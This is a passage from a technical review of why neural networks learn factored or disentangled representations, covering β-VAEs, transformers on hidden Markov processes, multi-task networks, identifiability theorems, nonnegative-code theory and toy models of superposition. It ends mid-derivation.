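In an ordinary β-VAE, the pressure to lower total correlation cannot select the axes. The distance between the latents' overall distribution and the prior is the sum of the total correlation and a separate term for each latent. Rotating the latents leaves this distance unchanged because the prior is rotationally symmetric. If a rotation lowers the total correlation, the other terms together rise by the same total, and β multiplies all the terms equally.

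The experiments also suggest that pressure towards independence is not enough to explain the alignment. Rolínek and colleagues used data that evenly filled a square, where the only pair of independent directions runs along the sides, but the linear β-VAE did not find those directions reliably. The β-VAE's MIG also collapsed on the altered pictures, even though the factors stayed independent. Simon and colleagues add that normalizing flows face the same pressure towards independence but usually do not disentangle.

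FactorVAE and β-TC-VAE can distinguish between the explanations because they give total correlation extra weight. On 3D Shapes, Simon and colleagues found an average MIG of 0.30 for FactorVAE and 0.29 for β-TC-VAE, compared with 0.23 for the β-VAE, but these differences are well within the spread between seeds. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally made the noisy latents less dependent on each other, but made their means, which the scores usually use, more dependent.

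*Disentangling Granularity* (2025) argues from more than 100,000 experiments that VAEs with an independence penalty tend to separate features of low complexity. This could be a distinct bias, or it could reflect variance if simple features also tend to change many pixels. Images in which a complex factor changes more pixels than a simple one would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Limited information and overlapping codes

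Another explanation concerns the limit on how much information the latents can carry. Burgess and colleagues argued in 2018 that a β-VAE finds components that contribute different amounts to the reconstruction. They also introduced a version that gradually raises the limit during training, so the encoder can learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that most reduces reconstruction error.

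A limit on information does not favour any rotation of the latents, because rotating them together with their noise leaves the information unchanged. But the limit can determine which factors the network represents at all. Burgess and colleagues suspected that the independent noise caused the alignment, so their account complements that of Rolínek and colleagues. The experiments with correlated noise kept β the same but did not match the amount of information in the latents. Matching that amount would show whether any of the drop in scores came from a change in information.

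*Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) also treats independence as insufficient, and points to overlap between codes. A higher β widens the noise around each picture's code, so the codes of different pictures overlap, and their prominent attributes then overlap in the latent layer too. Allen connects overlap to orthogonality. The noise restriction encourages orthogonal effects only where the noise reaches, so wider noise extends that region. Where regions overlap, the decoder has to satisfy several constraints at once.

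Allen tested a consequence of this by lowering β from 1 to 0.001 while training networks on dSprites. The trained networks had both good disentanglement and sharp reconstructions. This suggests that a network needs strong noise to find an aligned code but much less to keep it. A permanent limit on information would not explain that difference.

The loss of information at high β limits how far wider noise can help. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* proves that, in a linear model, the latents lose all information about the factors for any β above 1. The proof applies to a decoder that also learns the noise level in the pictures. The squared-error loss used here fixes that level, and a linear VAE then drops only directions whose variance is below β/2, so the result does not contradict the success of β = 4. To prevent the collapse, the paper adds a reconstruction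 penalty that β does not multiply, which kept scores stable over a much wider range of β.

### Nonlinear decoders and differences between runs

Rolínek and colleagues treat the decoder as linear around each picture. In *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024) replace this local approximation with a linear step followed by a nonlinear function, and prove that training favours orthogonal columns in the linear step. Their approximation lowered the error from 0.84 to 0.78 for the β-VAE on dSprites. The gain was similarly modest in most of their comparisons, but for the β-VAE on MPI3D the reported error rose from 0.52 to 0.80.

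Bhowal and colleagues also found that designs with more orthogonal linear steps had higher MIG. This is weak evidence of a causal link because they compared only three designs per data set. The interventions on the noise are more informative. Bhowal and colleagues regard the precise alignment of the latents as an open question.

Allen derived a version of the noise calculation that allows for curvature. Adapted to the loss used here, the best noise covariance C for a picture x satisfies

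C⁻¹ = I + (2/β) · average of [JᵀJ − (x − Dec(z))ᵀH],

where J is the decoder's Jacobian, H contains its second derivatives, and the average is over the noise. Independent noise means that C is diagonal, which encourages the right-hand side to be diagonal as well. The latents have orthogonal effects if JᵀJ is diagonal at every point, but the formula only concerns an average. Deviations can cancel between neighbouring points or between the two terms, and nothing constrains the decoder where no codes fall. Allen suggests that this is why VAEs disentangle so unreliably.

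Across seeds, training seems to settle into one of a few recurring solutions rather than just a random rotation. Zietlow and colleagues inspected four disentangled and four entangled β-VAEs trained on the original 3D Shapes. The disentangled ones encoded wall colour and viewing orientation in separate latents. The entangled ones all mixed the two factors in much the same way, with colour as the angle around the centre of a plane formed by two latents and orientation as the distance from that centre. The designed patterns made training more likely to reach an entangled solution. An average MIG can hide this because it may fall between the scores of two solutions and match none of the runs. Experiments on the cause of alignment should therefore also report how many runs reached each solution.

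## Testing the data and the tasks as causes: transformers and recurrent networks

A transformer that predicts the next token has no narrow layer of noisy latents and no penalty like the one in a β-VAE. Yet the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained represented five hidden processes in nearly separate subspaces. The cause may therefore lie in the data. To test this, researchers predict from the data alone what shape the activity should have under each possible representation, then train networks and see which shape appears. Other researchers vary the tasks a network performs and measure when separate factors emerge.

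### Predicting the shape of the activity

The method is easiest to follow with a hidden Markov model. The model has a hidden state that changes at random from step to step, and at each step it emits a visible symbol that depends on the state. Someone who sees only the symbols cannot know the state, so the best prediction of the next symbol uses a probability for each possible state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

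Three of the five processes were copies of a model called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols. In the main experiment, the model stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6, and each of the other symbols with probability 0.2. If an observer starts with equal probabilities for the three states and sees symbol 0, the belief state becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Allowing for a possible move changes it to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). It then becomes (0.73, 0.13, 0.13) if the next symbol is 0 again, or (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) if the next symbol is 1.

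The three probabilities add up to 1, so belief states vary in only two dimensions and lie in a triangle. Every sequence of symbols leads to a known point in that triangle, so researchers can draw the whole pattern of points before they train a network. The other two processes, called Bloch Walks, belong to a more general kind and use four symbols. Their equivalent of a belief state is a point in a disc, which also has two dimensions.

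Two processes with two states each are enough to compare the joint and factored codes. If p and q are the probabilities that each process is in its first state, the joint code stores the probability of every combination:

pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q).

These four numbers add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. The factored code stores p and q in perpendicular directions, so it needs only two. For five processes with three-dimensional states, the same calculation gives 242 dimensions for the joint code (3⁵ − 1) and 10 for the factored code (5 × 2).

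The factored code loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that an observer who has seen the current token can update its belief about each process without using its beliefs about the others. The processes may still influence each other. In one experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain, where the outputs of earlier processes determined the rules that later ones followed. Each token corresponds to one combination of outputs, so an observer who sees it knows which rules applied and can update each belief separately.

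### The representation after training

The five processes have 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations of outputs, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433 tokens. The main transformer had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on sequences of eight tokens. A linear regression recovered the belief states of all five processes from its activity, but it could also have recovered them from a joint code.

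The two codes differ in how many dimensions they need. Accounting for 95 per cent of the variance in the activity took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. A joint code has 242 dimensions, but about 135 would be enough to reach 95 per cent because its variance is spread unevenly. A stream of 120 dimensions is too small for a complete joint code, so Shai and colleagues also trained transformers with up to 480 dimensions. These still came close to the factored prediction, as did transformers trained on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens. With the chain of dependent processes, it took 10 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variance.

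A low count does not show that each process has its own subspace. To find the subspaces, the researchers used a procedure they call vary-one:

1. Fix the outputs of four processes, let the fifth vary, and record the activity.
2. Subtract the average activity, which removes the contribution of the four fixed processes.
3. Repeat this for many settings of the fixed processes, pool the results, and find their principal components. The first few components span the candidate subspace for the fifth process.

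They then measured the overlap of each pair of subspaces A and B as

overlap(A, B) = (1/d) Σᵢ cos² θᵢ,

where d is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the θᵢ are the principal angles between the two. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For two lines 45 degrees apart, it is 0.5.

Over training, the overlap between the first two components fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes. The overlaps in untrained networks were substantial, which makes it much more likely that training produced the separation. A low overlap alone could be an accident, because two random planes in 120 dimensions have an average overlap of only about 0.02. The separation was not exact, because the two Bloch Walks each needed about four dimensions instead of two.

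A second test compared the total number of dimensions the five subspaces span separately with the number they span together. After training, these were 14 and 12, and Shai and colleagues interpret the small difference as a sign that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. However, equal numbers would show only that the subspaces share no directions. For example, the code (s + p, p) represents size and position along lines 45 degrees apart, but the lines still span one dimension each and two together. The overlap measure is therefore better evidence for a factored representation.

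The separation begins in the embedding, before any layer has processed the token. The trained embedding matrix uses about 12 dimensions, the number needed to give each process its own subspace for its symbols, since three symbols take two dimensions and four take three. The network must have learned these symbols from the order of the tokens.

### Making the factored code inaccurate

When processes are independent, a factored code is smaller than a joint code and just as accurate, so a joint code has no advantage. Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones to test whether transformers learn a factored code even when it is less accurate.

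Replacing whole tokens with random ones links the beliefs about different processes. Suppose two processes are each in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the token shows both states, but half the time it is replaced by one of the four possible tokens chosen at random. After the token (0, 0), the probability that both states are 0 is 0.625, and each of the other three combinations has a probability of 0.125. Each process considered alone is in state 0 with probability 0.75. Multiplying the separate beliefs gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for both being 0 and 0.0625 for both being 1, half the correct value. The product is inaccurate because if one part of the token is wrong, the whole token was noise, so the other part is unreliable too.

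The researchers trained transformers at eight noise levels, with between none and half of the tokens randomised. At every level, the activity first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5 per cent noise, the activity stayed close to the factored prediction. With more noise, it gradually spread into more dimensions as the network learned to use the correlations. Even with half the tokens randomised, the final spread of variance was closer to that of a factored code than to that of a joint one.

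The early collapse is good evidence that the factored code is easier to reach. Shai and colleagues go further and attribute it to an architectural bias towards factoring. But networks often first learn the parts of a task that most improve predictions, and the separate beliefs probably improve predictions much more than the correlations between them. The collapse could then occur without any preference for factors. One could test this with data in which the correlations matter more for prediction than the separate states. If transformers still passed through a factored stage, that would be stronger evidence of a preference.

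Another possible explanation is the output layer. A transformer's final matrix produces scores that correspond to the logarithms of the token probabilities. For independent processes, the probability of a token is a product of five numbers, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, each of which depends on one process. The final matrix can compute this sum easily if the activity consists of five separate parts. This would explain why the activity divides into parts, but not why the parts are at right angles, since a matrix can also compute the sum from parts at other angles. Weight decay can't explain the right angles either, because these transformers were trained without it.

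The output layer would put the same pressure on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state forward. Shai and colleagues used the independent processes to train both ordinary recurrent networks (RNNs) and LSTMs, which have gates that control what the state keeps.

| Code or network | Dimensions for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Factored code, predicted | 10 |
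| Joint code, predicted | about 135 |
| Transformer, 120 dimensions, untrained | about 100 |
| Transformer, 120 dimensions, trained | 11 |
| RNN, 32 units, trained | about 10 |
| RNN, 64 units, trained | about 16 |

The larger RNN used more dimensions than it needed, and an LSTM with 32 units behaved like an RNN about twice its size. An RNN with 256 units had room for the whole joint code but still came much closer to the factored one. The data therefore seem to lead several architectures towards a factored code, although transformers reach it more exactly. The paper does not explain why the architectures differ.

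### What the counts of dimensions leave out

All these counts leave out the last 5 per cent of the variance, but a network can rely on activity with little variance, as Lampinen and colleagues found with their hard features. In the noisy experiments, the network might represent the correlations between processes in such low-variance directions. The count could then be near 10 even though the network represents the correlations, because the separate beliefs account for most of the variance.

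The experiments also cannot show whether the network represents hidden states or only the predictions that follow from them, because each process's belief state corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next symbol. Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by using processes in which two different belief states give the same next-symbol probabilities but different predictions further ahead.

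Shai and colleagues changed the training data but never the activity in the subspaces, which is the largest gap. Their appendices contain regressions, variance counts and angles, but no patching. A direct test would replace the activity in the two dimensions for one process with activity from another sequence. The predictions for that process should then change by a calculable amount, and those for the other four should stay the same.

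*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that Shai, Marzen and colleagues recovered the Mess3 triangle from a transformer in 2024 without testing the recovered directions causally. It runs causal tests on the same network, because the correct output for any belief state is known exactly. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a benchmark that requires interventions on individual states to have the predicted effect.

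Results from pretrained language models show why such tests are necessary. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences from hidden Markov models and patched the subspace that a probe had found for the belief state. The patching steered the output as intended. In OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, a probe also recovered the belief state accurately, but patching failed, even when it replaced the whole residual stream at that point.

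Separation may also depend on the layer. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a three-layer transformer on a similar mixture of five processes with different settings. At layer 1, for each process, the set of principal components that displayed it best also displayed at least one other process, which Levinson interprets as entanglement. This result is weaker evidence than a high subspace overlap would be, because principal components can mix two processes with similar variance even when the processes occupy perpendicular subspaces. Clusters of sparse-autoencoder latents recovered all five processes, with an average R² of 0.61.

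Levinson then searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for similar shapes. Position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single latent did in 5 of 13 candidate clusters and in none of the three control clusters. The steering results were less convincing, with the best candidate scoring 0.419 and the best control 0.358, so it remains unclear whether the model uses these shapes to track hidden states.

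*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* gives the closest account of a circuit, but for simpler data. It analyses transformers trained on single hidden Markov models. In one-layer networks, the attention layer performs only part of the belief update because it processes all positions in parallel. In deeper networks, later layers refine the result. Explaining how a transformer updates five beliefs without mixing them would require extending this analysis. The method of predicting the geometry also applies to data from several different generators. For such data, Ray, Riechers and Shai recovered a set of cones from a transformer's activity in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*. Each cone grows or shrinks with the evidence in the context.

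### Many tasks on the same factors

Classification tasks can also lead a network to separate factors. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) used one network to scramble five factors into a code of about 190 dimensions. They then trained a second network to answer several yes-or-no questions at once from this code. Each question divided the space of factor values along a randomly placed flat boundary, so the answer usually depended on several factors.

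To test the hidden layer, a linear model was fitted to predict one factor from the hidden activity on half the space, then tested on the other half. When the network was trained on a single question, the hidden activity collapsed onto a line and little else could be recovered. With eight questions, a linear classifier was over 90 per cent correct on the held-out half. With nine, a linear regression explained over 80 per cent of the variance in the factor's exact value, although the training labels were only yes or no.

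Johnston and Fusi explain this by the number of dimensions along which the answers vary. If P questions have flat boundaries in a space of D factors, the answers vary along roughly min(P, D) dimensions, because answers to different questions are correlated. The output layer computes each answer from a weighted sum of hidden activity, so training strengthens a component of that activity with the same number of dimensions. Once P exceeds D, the most efficient way to provide this component is to represent the factors themselves. The argument is approximate and works less well when there are few factors.

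They also ran a control that supports this explanation, dividing the space into a grid and randomly assigning yes or no to each cell. The network still had 15 questions to answer about the same inputs, but the answers were nearly uncorrelated and no longer followed the factors. Linear models then generalised poorly to the untested half, and finer grids made the problem worse, so having many tasks is not enough. When the researchers combined 15 questions that had flat boundaries with more than 45 grid questions, the factors were again largely recoverable, because only the flat-boundary questions shared a structure.

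This is close to a complete test of a cause in training, because the control keeps the number of tasks but removes their relation to the factors. However, the test measures linear decodability, which doesn't establish that the directions representing the factors are at right angles.

### What an optimal classifier must encode

Vafidis and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem for networks that receive noisy evidence over time. In their setting, each trial has a fixed point x*, whose D coordinates are the factors. At every step the network receives a new noisy measurement of x*, scrambled by a function that loses no information. At the end, it must say on which side of each boundary x* lies. The theorem has these conditions:

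- The measurements contain noise.
- There are at least as many boundaries as factors, and their directions span the whole space.
- The network is optimal, meaning that its outputs equal the true probabilities given the evidence so far.

The network must then encode μ, the best estimate of x* from the measurements. The reason is that each probability reveals how far μ is from a boundary. For a boundary c·x = b, where c has length 1, the probability of being on the positive side is

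P = Φ((c·μ − b)/r),

where Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v, and r is the remaining uncertainty, equal to the noise level divided by the square root of the number of measurements.

Suppose the estimate is (0.3, −0.1), r is 0.5, and two boundaries pass through zero with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The signed distances are 0.3 and 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.1. Dividing them by r gives 0.6 and 0.2, so the probabilities are Φ(0.6) = 0.726 and Φ(0.2) = 0.579.

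The calculation also works backwards. We recover 0.6 and 0.2 from the probabilities 0.726 and 0.579, and multiplying by 0.5 gives the distances 0.3 and 0.1. The first distance is the first coordinate, and the second coordinate is (0.1 − 0.6 × 0.3)/0.8 = −0.1. With only one boundary, every point along a line would give the same probability. Without noise, the probabilities would be 0 or 1, and we would learn only which side of each boundary the point is on, not how far away it is.

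A sigmoid, the usual S-shaped curve for probabilities, has almost the same shape as Φ. If the output function is a sigmoid, the scores that enter it are nearly proportional to the distances, so a weighted sum of the scores recovers the estimate. In the example, changing the first coordinate moves the two scores along (1, 0.6), and changing the second moves them along (0, 0.8). These directions are 59 degrees apart, so the scores are linearly decodable but not factored, which would require right angles. With many tasks whose boundaries are random, the directions approach 90 degrees.

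In the trained networks, another matrix maps the hidden neurons to these scores. Anything that can be decoded linearly from the scores can also be decoded linearly from the neurons, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. But directions that are at right angles in the scores may not be at right angles in the hidden layer, since the matrix can undo a skewed hidden code, as it can in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, so the hidden layer's angles have to be measured experimentally.

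Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 64 neurons on two factors. They fitted a linear model to predict the factors in three quadrants of the space and tested it on the fourth. The median r² over five networks was 0.96, almost the same as the 0.97 for a model fitted on all four quadrants. Most of the remaining error comes from noise in the measurements, which would prevent even an ideal observer from recovering the factors exactly.

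With more factors, the fit was poor when there were fewer tasks than factors and improved once there were at least as many. At that point, the fit for transformers was almost perfect and their factor directions were close to perpendicular. RNNs needed many more tasks before their factor directions were close to perpendicular. Most individual neurons in both architectures responded to both factors, so neither representation was axis-aligned.

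The researchers also varied the noise. An RNN trained without it did not develop the two-dimensional sheet of stable states where the other RNNs stored their estimates. Stronger noise during training improved generalisation to the untested quadrant, even though it made the training task harder. An RNN with three tasks and more noise could match one with twelve tasks and less. But the theorem gives only one set of sufficient conditions, and noise cannot be necessary in every case, since Johnston and Fusi's networks learned linearly decodable factors without it.

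The theorem also doesn't determine how a network computes its answers. Anyone who knows the boundaries can calculate the estimate from a network's correct probabilities, so the conclusion holds for any optimal system, however it works inside. A network might first compute the estimate and then compare it with each boundary, or it might compute each answer separately. The sheet of stable states is evidence for the first possibility in the RNNs, but it comes from analysing their dynamics, not from the theorem. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives exact solutions for how such representations develop during learning.

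### When data determine the factors and when training finds them

The multi-task theorem is part of the wider research on identifiability. Factors are identifiable if only one description of the data satisfies a stated set of assumptions, apart from harmless differences such as the factors' order or scale. Locatello and colleagues showed that assuming the factors are independent is not enough to make them identifiable, so researchers look for further assumptions that would.

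*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) bases its assumptions on how factors act on the data. It places almost no restriction on how often factor values occur together, so the factors may be strongly correlated. The table gives the main versions for images.

| Assumption | Requirement | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint effects | No pixel depends on two factors | Shadows, reflections, partly hidden objects |
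| Mutual non-inclusion | Effects may overlap, but neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's | An object visible only in its reflection |
| Sparsity gap | Any mixing of the factors increases the total number of effects on pixels | Factors that share more than half of their pixels |
| Additive effects | The picture is a sum of one part per factor | Shadows, reflections, partly hidden objects |

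As an example of the sparsity gap, suppose size affects pixels 1 to 3 and position affects pixels 3 to 5. Two latents that match the factors have 3 + 3 = 6 effects on pixels. A latent that mixes size and position affects at least pixels 1, 2, 4 and 5, even if its effects on pixel 3 cancel. A pair with a mixed latent therefore has at least 4 + 3 = 7 effects, so the code with the fewest effects keeps size and position separate. If the factors each affected four pixels and shared three, a mixed latent could cancel all three shared effects and affect only two pixels, so the sparsest code would mix the factors.

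Matthes and colleagues prove that any learned decoder that reproduces the data must separate the true factors if both the decoder and the true factors satisfy the same condition, either disjointness or sparsity, and no factor splits into smaller independent parts. Proving this under the other two conditions requires extra assumptions. In dSprites, size and position change many of the same pixels, so the disjointness condition fails and that version of the theorem doesn't apply.

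Such a theorem describes what a solution must look like, but does not show that training will find one. Matthes and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data with a penalty for latents that affect the same outputs. The autoencoders recovered the factors reliably when the factors' true effects overlapped little. As the overlap increased, training became more likely to end in a poor local minimum.

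Simon and colleagues had a similar problem with their normalizing flows, even on data designed to meet the conditions of their theorem. In most failed runs, the space of latents had folded onto itself, and further training distorted it locally without unfolding it. They used some knowledge of the data's range to add a penalty meant to keep points near the edge from leaving that range. Training could succeed without the penalty but got stuck more often.

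Different training runs can also reach the same wrong answer. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish statistical identifiability, meaning agreement between runs, from structural identifiability, meaning agreement with the true factors. The entangled β-VAEs that Zietlow and colleagues inspected illustrate the difference, because they all mixed wall colour and orientation in much the same way.

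Nelson and colleagues prove that the internal layers of a broad class of networks, including supervised ones, are nearly the same across training runs, apart from a limited set of transformations. Independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions, can remove much of the remaining linear difference, but it recovers the true factors only under further assumptions about how the data were generated. Researchers who find the same representation in every run therefore still need known factors, or an intervention on the data, to show that it is disentangled.

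## Testing limits on activity and capacity as causes

In the networks that Vafidis and colleagues trained on many tasks, two factors had separate directions, but most single neurons responded to both. So a cause that separates directions need not give each factor its own neurons. In VAEs, the independent noise on each latent favours aligning each factor with a single latent. Some networks without this noise also develop neurons that carry one factor each, and one proposed cause is a limit on how active the neurons can be. A shortage of neurons or dimensions could explain why such neurons often fail to appear.

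### The cheapest nonnegative code

Braun and colleagues showed that penalties on weights and activity can determine a linear network's hidden code up to a rotation or reflection. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that also requiring activity to be nonnegative can remove the remaining freedom. Firing rates in the brain and the outputs of ReLU units both meet this requirement.

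Suppose size s and position p are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. A neuron that encodes only size needs an offset of 1 to stay nonnegative, so its activity is s + 1. Its energy, the average squared activity, is the variance of s plus the squared offset, or 1/3 + 1. A second neuron that encodes only position has the same energy, so the total is 2(1/3 + 1) ≈ 2.67.

Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the neurons carry (s + p)/√2 and (s − p)/√2. Each neuron's variance is still 1/3, but the first neuron now falls to −√2 when s and p are both −1, and the second falls to −√2 when s is −1 and p is 1. Each neuron therefore needs an offset of √2, and the total energy rises to 2(1/3 + 2) = 4.67. If activity could be negative, neither code would need an offset, and each would have a total energy of 0.67.

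In general, let Mⱼₖ be the weight of factor k in neuron j, and let each factor have variance σ² and range from −a to a. With the smallest possible offsets, the energy is

E = (σ² + a²) Σⱼₖ Mⱼₖ² + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

The second term penalizes mixing and is zero only if no neuron has weights on two factors. It accounts for the extra 2 in the rotated code. The first term would vanish if all the weights shrank to zero, so to keep the activity up, the theorem also requires the next layer to reconstruct the data exactly using readout weights of a fixed total squared size.

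The full conditions are:

- The factors are independent and have the same variance and the same symmetric range.
- Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus an offset.
- The factors affect the data in orthogonal directions and equally strongly.
- The readout is exact and the size of its weights is fixed.
- Activity is never negative.

Under these conditions, every code with the lowest energy is axis-aligned, though several neurons may carry the same factor.

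The published theorem left out the second condition, and a later correction shows that the theorem fails without it. The counterexample uses four ReLU neurons that carry the positive and negative parts of (s + p)/√2 and (s − p)/√2. No neuron needs an offset, because one of each pair is silent whenever the other is active. Every neuron mixes the factors, but the code uses half the energy of the best linear code. Four neurons that carry the positive and negative parts of s and p separately would use the same energy, so minimising energy in this case favours neither mixing the factors nor separating them. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that, for nonlinear codes, the evidence comes from experiments.

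### Removing one constraint at a time

Whittington and colleagues trained several networks on data made from six independent factors. They imposed nonnegativity with a ReLU or a penalty on negative activity, and also penalized squared activity and squared weights.

| Network | How the data mix the factors | Layers with single-factor neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one hidden layer of 188 units | Linearly | The hidden layer |
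| ReLU, five hidden layers of 180 to 188 units | Linearly | All |
| ReLU, five hidden layers of 180 to 188 units | Linearly, then cubed | Only the later ones |
| Linear autoencoder, 10 latents | Linearly, into 50 numbers | The latents |
| Deep autoencoder, 10 latents | Through a small ReLU network | The latents |

In the one-hidden-layer network, removing any one of the three constraints left the neurons mixed, on average over five seeds. The autoencoders also separated the factors only with all the constraints in place. With cubed data, the early layers have to undo the cubing, so their activity can't be a linear function of the factors. The theorem applies only to layers where activity is linear in the factors, which is consistent with the separation in the later layers.

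A ReLU also makes activity sparse, meaning many units are inactive at any moment, so sparsity could have been the real cause. Whittington and colleagues tested this by penalising the sum of absolute activities in the one-hidden-layer setup. The penalty did not separate the factors at any strength they tried. The size and position example shows why. Without offsets, the average sum of absolute activities is 1 for the separate code and 0.94 for the rotated one, so the penalty favours mixing. The penalty did work for six categories when only one was present at a time. Sparse autoencoders use the same penalty, which suits features that are usually absent better than factors that always have some value.

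Whittington and colleagues also put a ReLU on the latent means of a VAE and penalised the weights in the dense layers of its decoder. On 3D Shapes, stronger weight penalties raised the MIG, generally above that of any β-VAE they trained. Adding only the ReLU also improved the β-VAE. These networks still had independent noise on each latent, so the results show only what the constraints add to the effect of the noise.

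### Which combinations of factors occur

The rotated code needs high activity because some inputs combine the lowest size with the lowest position. Suppose such inputs never occur, and the factors are evenly spread over the diamond where |s| + |p| is at most 1. Each factor still ranges from −1 to 1, so the separate code still needs offsets of 1. But (s + p)/√2 and (s − p)/√2 now go no lower than −0.71, so the rotated code needs offsets of only 0.71. Every variance is 1/6, so the total mean squared activity is 2(1/6 + 1) = 2.33 for the separate code and 2(1/6 + 1/2) = 1.33 for the rotated code, which means the code with the lowest activity is now mixed.

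The diamond changes two things at once. It removes the extreme combinations, and it also makes size and position statistically dependent, while their sum and difference become independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, separated the two explanations. They proved that in a linear autoencoder with nonnegative activity and penalties on energy, the neurons of the best code carry one factor each exactly when

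(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every way w of mixing factors. Here s lists the factors with their averages subtracted, min is the lowest value in the data, and the angle brackets denote an average. (The sign of each factor is chosen so that it extends no further below its average than above.) The left side contains the squared offset of a mixed neuron and a correction for correlations, and the right side contains the squared offsets of separate neurons. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't appear.

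For two uncorrelated factors that range from −1 to 1, one can picture the condition as a rubber band stretched around all the data points. The best code is axis-aligned if the band encloses the circle of radius 1. A full square of data meets this condition, but the diamond does not. One can cut a triangle with short sides of up to 0.59 off each corner of the square before the best code becomes mixed. Points inside the band matter only through their effect on the correlation, so the data can be heavily concentrated in the middle.

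In simulations, Dorrell and colleagues switched the best code from separate to mixed by removing a single data point. Across many generated data sets, the inequality predicted which codes would mix, while a measure of statistical dependence did not. The best code is extremely sensitive to single points because it must reconstruct the data exactly. When they allowed some error, the best code ignored very rare points.

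Dorrell and colleagues then tested whether nonlinear networks follow the same pattern. One network saw a 9 by 9 image with a single lit pixel. It had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and its place within the region ("what"). It had 25 hidden ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights. The researchers changed which combinations appeared in training, with five seeds per experiment:

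| Change to the training data | Independent? | Extreme combinations | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | All present | One factor each |
| Remove combinations from one corner | No | One corner missing | Mixed, once more than one combination is gone |
| Remove combinations along the diagonals, from the middle outwards | No | Mostly present | Much less mixing |
| Repeat combinations along a diagonal | No | All present | Much less mixing |

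The last two rows are the matched controls because they create comparable statistical dependence without removing a corner. The same pattern appeared in an autoencoder with three factors and six latents, and in an image autoencoder with 12 latents that had ten possible values each. Without the ReLU and the penalties, the what–where network mixed the factors even when they were independent. Range therefore determines whether neurons are separate or mixed only in networks with these constraints.

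Recurrent networks gave similar results. When a network has to output two waves, the waves act as the factors, and their frequencies determine which combinations occur. If one wave is cos(t) and the other cos(2t), the second is at its highest whenever the first is at its lowest. A neuron carrying cos(t) + 0.2 cos(2t) therefore needs an offset of only 0.8, and its square, 0.64, is less than the total of 1 + 0.04 for two separate neurons. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the two waves eventually come arbitrarily close to their lowest points together, and separate neurons have the smaller total. Both linear networks and ReLU networks with 16 hidden units mixed the waves when one frequency was double the other, and separated them when the ratio was irrational.

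Another experiment varied the dependence gradually. Linear recurrent networks moved through simulated rooms and output their position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the others it was in one of two fixed places. As the share of rooms with fixed rewards rose, position and displacement became more dependent, but separate neurons encoded them until every room had fixed rewards, which made some combinations of the two impossible. Dorrell and colleagues use this result to explain why two rodent studies reached different conclusions about whether rewards distort the brain's code for position.

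Dorrell and colleagues also show how a separated code can look mixed. One of their networks tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron encoded the position of a single object. To a researcher who knew about only two of the objects, neurons for the third would seem to respond to both. The team therefore measures how much information a neuron carries about one factor once all the others are known. This measure corrects only for correlations among the factors the researcher has listed.

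Other properties of the data matter besides range. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, extended the theorem to factors that affect the data in overlapping directions. The weight penalty then pushes the codes for those factors towards each other, which can mix factors that would otherwise stay separate or separate factors that would otherwise mix. They also found that splitting one variable between two rectified neurons, as in the counterexample to the original theorem, is best for variables that are active most of the time but not for sparse ones.

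### More features than dimensions

These theorems assume at least as many neurons as factors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the opposite case, in which a network has to store more features than it has dimensions. Their model compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and reconstructs it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Column Wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i.

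Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

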